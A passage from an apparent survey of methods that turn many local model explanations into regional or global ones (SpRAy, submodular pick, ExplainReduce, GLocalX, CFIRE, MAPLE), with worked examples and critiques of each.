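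The formula can also favor unnecessary splits when the explanations are SHAP scores, because these aren't slopes. For example, if $f(x) = x$, and $x$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, the scores are $+1$ and $-1$. Their spread is 1, and splitting the data at zero reduces it to 0, even though the feature has the same effect on both sides. Comparing how the output changes with the feature, as in the bicycle example, avoids this mistake.

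### Learning an input region and an output region together

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, do without local explanations altogether. They look for an input region $A$ and an output region $B$ such that the model's output falls in $B$ when, and only when, the input is in $A$. Their score is the product of two probabilities:

$$P\bigl(f(x) \in B \mid x \in A\bigr)\;\times\;P\bigl(f(x) \notin B \mid x \notin A\bigr).$$

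The lender's model from earlier refuses everyone whose debts exceed 30% of income. If $B$ is "refused" and $A$ is "debts above 30%", both probabilities are 1. If $A$ is "debts above 50%", the model still refuses everyone inside $A$, but it also refuses applicants with debts between 30% and 50%, who are outside $A$. If they make up a fifth of the applicants outside $A$, the score falls to 0.8. Both rules would have perfect precision as anchors, because precision is measured only on inputs that satisfy the rule.

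Chen and colleagues search for good regions among shapes with simple formulas and adjust the boundaries by gradient-based optimisation, so the model must be differentiable. They estimate the score by drawing real inputs from inside and outside $A$. With only one input from each side, even a badly placed region can get a high score by luck.

$A$ can also score well when it uses a feature that the model ignores, because each draw is a complete input with all its features. More draws don't solve this problem. For instance, if nearly all the lender's applicants with large debts lived in one district, a region defined by that district would score almost as well as one defined by debt. Chen and colleagues call their measure causal, but it can't distinguish these two regions when debt and district are correlated in the data.

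### What each kind of grouping can miss

Grouping inputs by explanation can put very different inputs in the same cluster. Meng and colleagues consider this a fault because such a cluster can't be described as one connected part of the input space. But it helps someone looking for a hidden shortcut. The horse pictures with the tag had little else in common, so a method that required similar pictures within each group might well have scattered them.

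Regions are more useful than clusters for explaining new inputs. An analyst can see at once that a new day is a working day and apply the explanation for working days. To place a new picture in one of SpRAy's clusters, the analyst must first compute its relevance map, which is already an explanation of that picture.

Sometimes the useful groups are known in advance. In *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) explain a model that detects chatbots posing as customers. They group pieces of text by what the speaker is doing, such as stating which area a hotel should be in, and aggregate the attributions within each group. When a new message arrives, their system looks up the words that mattered most for the kinds of act in that message. This requires no clustering, but it can't reveal a group that nobody has labeled.

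Another problem is that relevance maps show which parts of an image the model used, but not which features of those parts. Two maps can be nearly identical even when the model responded to background colour in one picture and background texture in the other. Delzer and Bender recommend computing relevance at a deeper layer of the network, where different features tend to activate different channels. SpRAy can then separate features that overlap in the image, but people can no longer read the maps as pictures.

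SpRAy can also split pictures that were classified for the same reason into separate clusters. The Fisher vector classifier relied on the source tag in both upright and wide pictures, but SpRAy put them in different clusters, presumably because the tag ended up in different cells of the grid. Comparing maps cell by cell works best when the important features are always in the same place, a point Meng and colleagues make about handwritten digits, which are centred and cropped. The tag and the padding also had fairly fixed positions, so they were favourable cases for SpRAy. A misleading object that moves around the picture would be harder to find.

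### Telling a real cluster from an artefact

Clustering algorithms can return groups even when the data has none, so a cluster needs independent support. One simple check is to run the method again and compare the groups. Meng and colleagues did this, measuring agreement between runs with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. On the bicycle data, CohEx scored only 0.44, while REPID scored 1. CohEx starts from random centres, and quite different cohorts can apparently give a similarly low spread. But REPID's score isn't strong evidence that its groups are real, because an algorithm with no random steps returns the same groups every time, even if they are wrong.

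Splitting the data in half is a better test, since a pattern that depends on a few unusual inputs is unlikely to appear in both halves. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on five image classifiers. They studied 12 behaviours, such as recognising cars correctly or misclassifying trucks, and collected images on which a model showed each behaviour. Each behaviour had at most 700 images, and mistakes usually had fewer than 100.

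Their explanations consist of concepts such as "taxi" or "wheel", which they represent as directions in the model's internal activations. For each image they erased different combinations of concepts. They looked for small sets that were enough to preserve the prediction by themselves, and for small sets whose removal changed it. Then they divided the images of each behaviour randomly into two halves, listed the $K$ most frequent explanations in each half, and computed

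$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{number of explanations on both lists}}{\text{number of different explanations on the two lists together}}.$$

$K$ ranged from 1 to 5. If two lists of five share four explanations, their overlap is 4/6, or 0.67, and if they share three, it is 3/7, or 0.43. The measure is strict, because two explanations that differ by a single concept count as different.

In most cases the most frequent explanations were stable across the halves, for both correct and incorrect predictions, although some combinations of methods had no overlap. For each of the four behaviours that Canizales and colleagues discuss in detail, at least one way of erasing concepts produced a set of five or fewer explanations that together applied to every image. When they mixed images from different behaviours, each explanation applied to a much smaller share of the images, so the common explanations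 weren't simply ones that fit any image.

Canizales and colleagues argue that so much overlap could hardly arise by chance, given the thousands of possible explanations. This is convincing for random variation between images, but both halves share the same model, list of concepts and erasure method, so any error these introduce will appear in both. One of the five most widely applicable explanations for correctly recognised ships combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". For correctly recognised cars, the top two explanations included "taxi" with one erasure method and "civic" with another. It would therefore be useful to repeat the test with a different erasure method, as well as splitting the images.

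The same test would work for SpRAy, by clustering each half of the maps separately. The source-tag cluster would probably pass, since a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. The division between upright and wide pictures would probably pass too, even though it doesn't reflect two different reasons, so a stable cluster may still need interpretation.

This interpretation can easily go wrong, as it did with the hurdles in the horse pictures. Both classifiers recognised more of the horses in pictures with hurdles, which suggests that both relied on the hurdles. The relevance maps supported this for the Fisher vector classifier, but the neural network was responding to the horse and the rider's knees. Pictures with hurdles often show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and the network did well on that pose. Editing the hurdles out of the pictures, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag,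 would directly test whether the classifiers relied on them.

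## Reducing many explanations to a small set

A collection of thousands of explanations, or even a single cluster of them, is usually too large for anyone to read. One remedy is to select a few of the explanations, and another is to merge explanations into new, more general rules. A selected explanation is exactly what the explainer produced for a real input, but a merged rule may differ from every explanation that went into it.

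### Submodular pick

LIME includes a selection method called submodular pick, which Ribeiro and colleagues designed for users who have time for only a few explanations before deciding whether to trust a model. It could expose faults like one in a medical dataset where patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the outcome, because a user would notice the problem immediately on seeing the ID number listed in an explanation.

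Let $W_{ij}$ be the weight of feature $j$ in explanation $i$, and let $I_j$ be the feature's importance by LIME's square-root formula. For a budget of $B$ explanations, submodular pick looks for the set $V$ of at most $B$ that maximises

$$c(V) = \sum_{j} I_j \cdot \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{some } i \in V \text{ has } W_{ij} \neq 0\bigr].$$

Each feature counts once, however many of the chosen explanations contain it. Checking every possible set would take too long, so the method greedily adds the explanation that raises $c(V)$ the most at each step.

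Suppose "Posting" has an importance of 10, "Host" 8, "God" 6 and "Bible" 5. Explanation A contains "Posting" and "Host", B contains "Posting" and "God", and C contains "God" and "Bible". Their separate values are 18, 16 and 11, so the method picks A first. B would then add only 6, because A already covers "Posting", while C would add 11. The method picks C next, although B has the higher value on its own. This preference for diversity comes from a property called submodularity, which means that an explanation never adds more value after other explanations have been picked than it would have added before.

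However, the objective depends on which features a set of explanations includes, regardless of how they affect the output. If a feature raises the output for some inputs and lowers it for others, one explanation with a positive weight is enough to cover it, and adding another with a negative weight does not increase that feature's contribution to the objective. The method also inherits the square-root formula's bias towards common words.

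Selection also can't reveal anything missing from all the explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro". LIME explains images by greying out patches, and a list of patches can't express an overall tint. The lender's 30% debt threshold causes a similar problem. If every local explanation gives the debt ratio a weight of zero, the chosen set can cover all the features that count as important without covering the debt ratio, the only feature the model uses.

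### Selection by integer programming

Submodular pick doesn't specify which inputs each chosen explanation applies to. In *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020) apply each explanation $g_i$ to every input within a user-supplied radius $r_i$ of its source point. The coverage of a set is the number of data points within the radius of at least one chosen explanation. An explanation's fidelity is the share of points within its radius where it gives the same class as the model, and the set's fidelity is the lowest fidelity of any explanation in it. They chose the lowest rather than the average because they had medical uses in mind, where every explanation should meet a minimum standard.

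The user also sets a budget of $K$ explanations and a minimum fidelity $\varphi$. The method then looks for the set with the largest coverage that meets both limits. Li, Cummings and Mintz write this as an integer program, a type of optimisation problem for which good commercial software exists. Its variables can only be 0 or 1. For example, $z_{ij}$ is 1 if explanation $i$ is in the set and covers point $j$. If $a_{ij}$ is 1 where $g_i$ agrees with the model at $x_j$ and 0 elsewhere, the fidelity requirement is

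$$\sum_{j} (a_{ij} - \varphi)\, z_{ij} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

With $\varphi = 0.9$, each correct point adds 0.1 and each wrong one subtracts 0.9, so nine correct points offset one wrong point.

The published program forces $z_{ij}$ to be 0 outside the radius but doesn't force it to be 1 inside. An explanation that is right for only 5 of the 10 points within its radius could pass, because the solver may count just those 5. Requiring $z_{ij} = 1$ for every point within the radius of a chosen explanation would fix this.

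Li, Cummings and Mintz tested the method on a random forest that sorted people into four types of Parkinson's progression and a fifth group without the disease. The data came from a study of 779 people. With $\varphi = 0.9$, the chosen explanations had a fidelity of 90% but covered only 40% to 50% of the data. Decision trees that imitated the whole model covered everyone, with a fidelity of about 70%. The local explanations may not have been better where they applied, because a tree with 90% fidelity on the easier half of the people and 50% on the rest would also average 70%. When the task was only to tell whether a person had Parkinson's, the method did not beat the trees in fidelity or coverage.

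It covered more people than submodular pick or anchors at every budget. But it works only for classifiers, and it needs a sensible measure of distance between inputs. It can also be slow, as Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) point out in *EXPLAINREDUCE*. The program has a variable for every pair of points, or a million variables for 1,000 points.

### ExplainReduce and the loss matrix

Seppäläinen and colleagues noticed that neighbouring inputs often have nearly interchangeable explanations, so much of a large collection is redundant. Their method, ExplainReduce, tests every explanation on every data point and selects a few, called a proxy set, to stand in for all of them. The method works for regression and classification, and with any explanation that can make predictions for other inputs, such as a linear model or a rule.

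With $m$ explanations and $n$ data points, the results of the tests form an $m \times n$ loss matrix:

$$L_{ij} = \ell\bigl(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)\bigr).$$

Here $\ell$ measures the error, for instance as a squared difference. An explanation is good enough for a point if the loss is at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The coverage of a proxy set $S$ is the share of points for which at least one proxy is good enough:

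$$C(S,\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\Bigl|\bigl\{\,j : \min_{i \in S} L_{ij} \le \varepsilon\,\bigr\}\Bigr|.$$

The user chooses the number of proxies, $k$, and one of three objectives:

- **Maximum coverage** maximises $C(S,\varepsilon)$.
- **Minimum loss** minimises the average loss when each point uses its best proxy, $\mathcal{L}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \min_{i \in S} L_{ij}$.
- **Balanced** maximises $\lambda\, C(S,\varepsilon) + (1-\lambda)\,\dfrac{\mathcal{L}_{base} - \mathcal{L}(S)}{\mathcal{L}_{base}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{base}$ is the average loss of some simple starting point. Seppäläinen and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.5$ and found that the results were not very sensitive to it.

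A small example shows how the objectives can disagree. Take three explanations, five points and a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1$.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | $x_5$ | Points covered | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.4 |
| $g_2$ | 0 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| $g_3$ | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.8 |

For $k = 2$ there are three possible proxy sets. A set's loss at each point is the smaller of its two entries in that point's column.

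| Proxy set | Smallest losses | Coverage | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1, g_2$ | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 80% | 0.4 |
| $g_1, g_3$ | 5, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 80% | 1.2 |
| $g_2, g_3$ | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 0.8 |

Maximum coverage selects $g_2$ and $g_3$, which are good enough for all five points. Minimum loss selects $g_1$ and $g_2$, which are perfect for four points and miss the fifth. The balanced choice depends on the baseline. If $\mathcal{L}_{base}$ is 4, the score is 0.90 for $g_2$ and $g_3$ and 0.85 for $g_1$ and $g_2$. If the baseline is the best single explanation, with a loss of 1.4, the scores are 0.71 and 0.76, so $g_1$ and $g_2$ score higher. Reporting only $\lambda$ therefore does not fully specify the trade-off.

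### The greedy guarantee and its limits

Finding the best proxy set exactly can be very slow, so ExplainReduce also uses a greedy algorithm. In the example, $g_1$ and $g_3$ tie for first pick because each covers three points. Picking $g_3$ and then $g_2$ brings coverage to 100%, but starting with $g_1$ limits it to 80%.

There is a limit to how badly this can go. Let $C^*$ be the coverage of the best set of $k$ explanations, and let $C_t$ be the greedy coverage after $t$ steps. The best set covers at least $C^* - C_t$ that the greedy set does not yet cover. It has only $k$ members, so one of them must add at least $(C^* - C_t)/k$. The greedy algorithm takes the largest gain available, and the gap therefore shrinks by a factor of at least $(k-1)/k$ at each step. After $k$ steps,

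$$C_k \ge \left(1 - \Bigl(\frac{k-1}{k}\Bigr)^{k}\right) C^*.$$

Greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 75% of the optimal coverage for $k=2$ and 67% for $k=5$, and the guarantee never falls below $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. In tests with 100 LIME explanations and five proxies on four datasets, greedy coverage averaged 97% to 99% of the optimum.

For minimum loss, the 63% guarantee applies to the reduction from the baseline, not to the loss itself. If the baseline loss is 10 and the best possible is 1, the greedy algorithm must achieve at least 63% of the possible reduction of 9, so its loss could be as high as 4.3. In the same tests, the greedy algorithm's loss on the original data was between 1.25 and 2.08 times the minimum on average, depending on the dataset. On new data, the ratio was only 1.01 to 1.20. An exact search is therefore hardly worthwhile, since most of its advantage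 disappears on new inputs.

None of these guarantees extends to new inputs. The proof compares two sets on the columns of one matrix, and a new input has no column there, so all the proxies could be wrong on it. Seppäläinen and colleagues recommend checking the proxies on separate validation data.

Even on the original data, high coverage can be misleading because each point gets whichever proxy fits its output best. If outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the tolerance is an absolute error of 0.1, five constant proxies that predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover every input but contain no information about any feature. Testing on new inputs guards against this if each input's proxy is chosen without using the model's output.

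### How well five proxies do

The main experiments passed this stricter test. Seppäläinen and colleagues used LIME, SHAP and SLISEMAP, which fits linear explanations and places inputs with similar explanations close together in a plane. They made 500 explanations for each model, reduced them to a few proxies, and assigned new inputs to proxies by distance in the input space. The models included neural networks, random forests and support vector machines, and the data included air quality, car prices and the properties of small molecules.

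The paper discusses three datasets in detail, covering gas turbines, particle jets and molecules. On these, as few as five proxies selected from 500 explanations matched or beat the full set on new data. Selection can improve results presumably because it removes explanations that fit little beyond the points they were generated for.

Random selection and clustering came fairly close to the greedy methods in fidelity, although optimisation consistently beat random selection. To cluster, Seppäläinen and colleagues applied k-means to the inputs, the explanations' coefficients or the columns of the loss matrix, and kept the explanation nearest to the centre of each cluster. Clustering was clearly worse at covering the data, and it fell further behind when there were fewer explanations to select from. The good results for random selection suggest that the success owes more to redundancy in the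 collection than to careful optimisation.

Seppäläinen and colleagues tested ExplainReduce on an artificial dataset for which they knew the right answer. The inputs formed four groups, each with its own linear relationship between features and output. ExplainReduce selected four proxies with coefficients close to the true ones, and it assigned most new inputs to the proxy for the correct group. Four proxies for a classifier of simulated particle jets also agreed with physical theory, including the prediction that wider jets tend to come from gluons rather than quarks.

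### Merging rules with GLocalX

Merging can produce a description that is more general than any of the original explanations. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, do this for if-then rules. They start with one rule per input, made by an explainer called LORE, and treat each rule as a set of its own. GLocalX then builds a hierarchy:

1. It measures the similarity of each pair of rule sets by their overlap, the number of inputs that both sets cover divided by the number that at least one covers.
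2. It takes the most similar pair and merges it, using a random batch of 128 inputs to see where the rules agree and conflict.
3. It keeps the merged set if this does not worsen the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards fidelity and penalises long rules. Otherwise it tries the next pair.
4. It repeats these steps until no merge passes the test, and then discards the least faithful rules.

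A "join" merges rules that apply to the same input and agree on the outcome. It widens the conditions they share and drops the others. For example, "deny office clerks aged 50 or over" and "deny anyone aged 40 or over" become "deny anyone aged 40 or over". If the outcomes differ, a "cut" keeps the more faithful rule and narrows the other.

The cut can remove too much because it treats each feature separately. Suppose the more faithful rule predicts refusal for people aged 25 or over who ask for at least 10,000 euros, while the other predicts acceptance for people aged 20 or over who ask for more than 8,000. After the cut, the second rule applies only to people aged 20 to 25 who ask for 8,000 to 10,000. A 40-year-old who asks for 9,000 was covered only by the second rule, so there was no conflict to resolve, but now neither rule applies. GLocalX predicts the majority class for such people.

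Setzu and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. Random forests were the only type of model they explained on all four. The table gives the fidelity on held-out data, with the number of rules in brackets.

| Dataset | GLocalX | Pruned tree | CPAR | Full tree | All local rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.902 (10) | 0.935 (26) | 0.944 (107) | 0.959 (926) | 0.876 |
| Reoffending | 0.870 (6) | 0.886 (30) | 0.908 (53) | 0.906 (452) | 0.658 |
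| Tax fraud | 0.854 (26) | 0.836 (28) | 0.850 (221) | 0.853 (976) | 0.794 |
| Credit | 0.786 (2) | 0.796 (28) | 0.773 (18) | 0.830 (76) | 0.766 |

CPAR is an older method that learns rules directly from data. Using all the local rules together gave the worst results on every dataset, so GLocalX improves the results as well as shortening the list. Its advantage over the pruned tree is smaller. The tree learns from the model's outputs without local explanations, and it had slightly higher fidelity on three of the four datasets. The tree needed more rules, though they were shorter on average. GLocalX is therefore most useful when someone has local rules but not the data. When it received only the rules and rough information about the features' distributions, its fidelity fell by at most about three percentage points.

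Even a list of six rules can be confusing. For the reoffending data, Setzu and colleagues list six rules that GLocalX derived from about 1,500 local rules. Three of the six are special cases of other rules with the same outcome. The labels also seem to be swapped. One rule predicts that men under 45 with at least four prior offences will not reoffend, but Setzu and colleagues report that people covered by the rules for reoffending have an average of about ten prior offences, and those covered by the other rules have fewer than three.

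### Finding rules from sets of important features

*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) uses the explanations only to find which features matter together, and then learns new rules from the data instead of merging the explanations. It first reduces each attribution to its important features, those with more than 1% of the total absolute score. It then looks for sets of features that occur together in at least 1% of the explanations for a class.

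There can be far too many frequent sets, because every subset of a frequent set is also frequent. CFIRE therefore keeps only closed sets. A set is closed if adding any other feature would make it appear in fewer explanations. Suppose the important features are {income, debt} for two applicants, {income, debt, age} for a third and {age} for a fourth. Four sets occur at least twice: {income}, {debt}, {income, debt} and {age}. Only the last two are closed, because income and debt always appear together.

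For each closed set of features, CFIRE draws the smallest box around the inputs whose explanations contain the set. The box limits only the features in the set. If it includes too many inputs from other classes, a decision tree divides it into smaller boxes. Each box is a rule, such as "income is between 20,000 and 35,000 and debt ratio is between 0.3 and 0.6". The greedy algorithm then selects a small number of boxes that together cover the inputs of the class.

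Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 14 datasets with 50 neural networks each. They measured F1, which combines the accuracy of the rules with how many inputs they cover. Their main baseline was a greedy selection of anchors. With the same maximum number of rules, CFIRE had the higher F1 on 13 datasets. Without that limit, the anchors had the higher F1 on 8 of the 14, usually with far more rules. On one credit dataset, the anchors reached 0.89 with 68 rules, while CFIRE reached 0.86 with 14. On spam emails, CFIRE reached 0.87 and the anchors 0.76, and CFIRE used fewer than half as many rules. CEGA, an earlier method that also looks for frequent sets of features, never exceeded 0.57 on the seven datasets it could handle. Müller and colleagues attribute this to its limit of three features per set, which makes the boxes too general.

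CFIRE also produced usable rules for every class in all but 13 of the 700 networks, while anchors with the same budget failed to do so for 564. However, CFIRE's boxes never extend beyond the inputs it has seen, so new inputs can fall outside all of them. On a wine dataset, the rules had a precision of 0.85 but an F1 of only 0.66.

The choice of local explainer had a large effect on F1. On the wine data, F1 was 0.70 with LIME, 0.66 with KernelSHAP and 0.40 with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. CFIRE therefore tries all three and keeps the rules that are most accurate on the data it started from. But high accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right. For one network that predicted blood donations, LIME's rules used a person's most recent donation to identify donors (F1 0.899), while the rules from integrated gradients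 used it to identify non-donors (F1 0.895).

### Selecting and merging beyond tables

Both approaches need a way to tell whether two explanations refer to the same thing. This is easy in a table, where each column has a fixed meaning, but not in images. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) solves this by matching the regions of each picture to the labelled parts of a similar picture. A greedy search can then find a short part-based explanation that covers the model's predictions for the whole dataset.

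*L2GTX* (2026) combines selection and merging for time series. It selects a fixed number of representative series and groups the events, such as peaks or rises, from their explanations. It then describes each group of peaks by their average time and height, with standard deviations. This works if the events in a group are alike. But if half the peaks in a group came at minute 10 and half at minute 50, the description would be "minute 30, plus or minus 20", even though no peak occurred at minute 30.

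*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) applies merging to explanations of language models that grade text. Each local rule lists the concepts for and against a decision. The method joins the rules into a graph that preserves these relationships, so a summary can still show which considerations outweighed others.

### What a smaller set gives up

Adding explanations brings diminishing returns. In the example loss matrix, the lowest possible average loss is 1.4 with one explanation, 0.4 with two and 0.2 with all three. No greedy step gains more than the one before it, which helps explain why five proxies can do nearly as well as 500.

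An auditor may most need the explanations that come last in this order. If a model treats 2% of its inputs in an unusual way, a proxy for that group can raise coverage by at most 2 percentage points once other proxies cover the rest. A set limited to five proxies will probably include one for a larger group instead. A small set that maximises coverage therefore describes the model's usual behaviour well but tends to leave out rare failures. Seppäläinen and colleagues suggest treating an input that no proxy fits as a possible outlier.

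Keeping more rules can also lower fidelity. When Setzu and colleagues explained a neural network on the income data, 53 of GLocalX's rules gave a fidelity of 0.872, while the best 10 alone gave 0.911. Weak rules can do harm because GLocalX must choose between conflicting rules and has no way to determine which is right for the input. In ExplainReduce, extra proxies can't reduce coverage on the original data, because each point uses its best proxy.

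Some users may not need a small set. Vasu and Mangannavar (*GLARE*, 2026) argue that a faithful global explanation of an image classifier may require thousands of rules, and that people usually have specific questions, such as whether the model relies on snow to recognise wolves. They store the local explanations in a database and use a language model to translate questions into database queries. On 500 test questions, the best versions returned the right result about 95% of the time, and about 90% when the database covered a new set of images and objects. Querying the full database avoids discarding rare cases, but users must think of the right question, and the answers can be no more accurate than the stored explanations.

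## Finding thresholds from the weights on training points

Selecting or merging explanations can't recover a threshold effect that none of them shows. For each input, MAPLE produces a linear explanation and a weight for every training point. The pattern of these weights along a feature can reveal a jump that the linear explanation misses.

### How MAPLE builds an explanation

LIME uses a fixed distance measure to decide which points are close to $x$. Such measures can work badly when there are many features, because two points may differ mainly in features that have no effect on the output. *Supervised Neighborhoods for Distributed Nonparametric Regression* (Bloniarz, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2016) proposed using the outputs to learn which points are close. The paper's method, SILO, fits a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and treats two points as close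 if the trees often put them in the same leaf. The points close to $x$ in this sense form its supervised neighbourhood. They tend to have similar outputs to $x$ because trees split where the output changes.

MAPLE combines SILO with a method for choosing features, called DStump. To explain a model $f$, it first fits a forest of $K$ trees to the model's outputs $f(x_i)$ on the training points. It then weights the training points. Let $c_k(x_i,x)$ be 1 if tree $k$ puts $x_i$ in the same leaf as $x$ and 0 if not, and let $n_k(x)$ be the number of training points in that leaf. The weight of $x_i$ is

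$$w_i(x) = \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{c_1(x_i,x)}{n_1(x)} + \dots + \frac{c_K(x_i,x)}{n_K(x)}\right).$$

Suppose there are two trees, and the leaf that contains $x$ holds five training points in the first tree and two in the second. A point that shares both leaves with $x$ gets a weight of $\tfrac12(\tfrac15+\tfrac12) = 0.35$, and a point that shares only the first gets 0.1. The weights always add up to 1 and form the local training distribution.

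Averaging the outputs with these weights gives the forest's prediction if every tree used all the training points. Most forests instead grow each tree on a random resample. *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (2022) gives refined weights that reproduce the predictions of these forests exactly.

The third step selects features using the root of each tree, where the first split divides all of the tree's data. MAPLE scores the feature used in that split by how much the split reduces the variance of the outputs. It then adds up each feature's scores over all the trees and keeps the $d$ features with the highest totals, choosing the $d$ that gives the best accuracy on validation data.

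Finally, MAPLE solves a weighted linear regression. If $z_i$ contains the selected features of $x_i$ and a constant 1, the coefficients are

$$\hat\beta_x = \arg\min_{\beta}\sum_{i} w_i(x)\,\bigl(f(x_i)-\beta^\top z_i\bigr)^2,$$

and the explanation is $g_x(x') = \hat\beta_x^\top z'$. With the true labels in place of $f(x_i)$, the same procedure yields a predictor that explains itself.

This procedure does not limit $d$ to what a person can read. Koriche and colleagues left MAPLE out of one comparison because its explanations exceeded the five-feature limit.

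### Why the slope misses a step

Suppose a model has one feature and outputs 0 when that feature is below 0.5 and 1 when it is above. The training points are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Every tree splits at 0.5 and then stops, because further splits would not improve the fit.

At $x = 0.45$, the five points from 0.05 to 0.45 each get a weight of 1/5, and the other five get a weight of 0. The average position of the weighted points is 0.25. Their outputs are all 0, so the fitted line is flat. At $x = 0.55$, only the points from 0.55 to 0.95 get weight. Their average position is 0.75, and the fitted line is flat at 1. The slope is zero at both inputs, even though the output jumps from 0 to 1 between them.

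Each of these slopes is correct on its own side of the step. But a feature the model ignores also has a slope of zero, so a zero coefficient can mean either an inactive feature or a nearby step.

The weights can separate the two cases. If the model ignores a feature, the trees split on other features, and the weighted points spread over the ignored feature's whole range. If the output rises steadily with the feature, the trees split in many places and the weighted points stay close to $x$. The table shows roughly where the weighted points would lie on average in each case.

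| | Steady rise | Step at 0.5 | Ignored feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0.25$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| $x = 0.45$ | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| $x = 0.55$ | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| $x = 0.75$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Fitted slope | positive | zero | zero |

A neighbourhood centred on $x$ would lead to a different error. A line fitted at $x = 0.45$ to the points 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55, with equal weights, has a slope of 5. The reader could at least tell from this slope that the feature matters, but the line predicts a rise of 0.5 between 0.45 and 0.55, where the true rise is 1.

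### Two diagnostics

Plumb and colleagues turn this into two diagnostics. The first is a box plot of one feature's values among the most heavily weighted training points. If $x$ lies near one end of the box, there may be a step just beyond that end. At $x = 0.45$, the whole box lies at or to the left of $x$, which suggests a step to the right of $x$.

The second diagnostic is a grid search. The analyst moves $x$ along the feature in small steps, recomputes the weights each time, and looks for abrupt changes in the boundaries of the box. In the example, the weighted points run from 0.05 to 0.45 until $x$ passes 0.5, and from 0.55 to 0.95 after that. This also locates the step to within the gap between neighbouring training points.

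The grid search is more reliable than looking for off-centre boxes. An off-centre box can be a false alarm, because for a feature the model doesn't use, the weighted points average 0.5 even when $x$ is 0.25. Boxes are also off-centre near the edge of the data, where there are no points on one side. In the table, the box for the step function is perfectly centred at $x = 0.25$, so it gives no sign of the threshold.

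Abrupt changes in the weights can have other causes. If the training data had no points between 0.4 and 0.6, the weights would jump across the gap even for a steady rise. Correlated features can also mislead. When debt and district go together, as in the earlier lender example, a jump at the debt threshold will come with a jump in district. An analyst can check for both problems by changing only the suspect feature and seeing whether the model's output jumps. An analyst studying a single feature could do this from the start, as GADGET does when it looks for regions. The weights are more useful when changing one feature alone would create unrealistic inputs, because they refer only to real training points.

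Plumb and colleagues tried the diagnostics on three artificial functions: a linear one, one with a short steep section, and a step. Each dataset had 200 points and five features, and the box plots used the 20 most influential points. The boundaries moved gradually for the linear function and changed abruptly for the other two. A reviewer objected that the paper showed this only on simulated data and asked for similar plots on real data. The test was also easy because the experimenters knew which feature to examine. With 100 features, an analyst might have to run 100 grid searches, and the result for each feature could depend on the values of the others.

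### The original comparison with LIME

The paper's experiments on real data measure how accurate the linear explanations are, not how well the weights reveal thresholds. In the comparison with LIME described earlier, MAPLE did better in the narrow neighbourhood ($\sigma = 0.1$) on every dataset except Crimes, but LIME did better in the wide one ($\sigma = 0.25$) on the datasets with the most features.

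The test points are typically farther from $x$ when there are more features. If each of $d$ features varies independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the typical distance is $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, that is about 0.7 for 7 features and 2.5 for 102. This supports the view of Plumb and colleagues that 0.25 is too wide when there are many features, but it also means that the same $\sigma$ tests locality at different distances on datasets with different numbers of features.

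Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that researchers should report the choice of neighbourhood, among other assumptions, alongside an attribution. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) describes a case in which the surrogate happened to match the model better far from the explained input than near it. Most of the test points were far away, so the average error understated the error near the input. The paper recommends checking the error at the input as well as the average.

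The reviewers of the MAPLE paper also objected that the largest dataset had only 2,214 examples, and that the paper didn't compare the quality of MAPLE's explanations with SILO's, so readers could not tell whether selecting features helped. The authors replied that SILO would use many more features, which would make its explanations more complex. One reviewer suggested choosing $d$ to give the best explanations rather than the best predictions.

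### Later tests of the slopes

MAPLE's lead over LIME has only partly held up. In their 2019 work on training models to be easier to explain, Plumb and colleagues also tested both methods on ordinary neural networks. The table gives the errors over a neighbourhood with $\sigma = 0.1$. The outputs had a variance of one, so the errors are on comparable scales.

| Dataset | Features | LIME | MAPLE |
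|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel economy | 7 | 0.041 | 0.018 |
| Housing | 11 | 0.140 | 0.066 |
| Red wine | 11 | 0.033 | 0.013 |
| Day | 14 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| Music | 69 | 0.112 | 0.18 |
| Communities | 102 | 0.110 | 0.31 |

MAPLE had less than half LIME's error on the first three datasets, but LIME was better on the two with the most features, even in the narrow neighbourhood. This is probably because MAPLE fits its line to real training points, and few of these are close to $x$ when there are many features. On the communities data, MAPLE's error rose from 0.16 at the explained inputs to 0.31 in the neighbourhood around them, whereas LIME's hardly changed.

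MAPLE's explanations also differed more between nearby inputs on five of the six datasets. This may be because the neighbours of $x$ change suddenly when it crosses a split, which is the same property that makes the diagnostics work.

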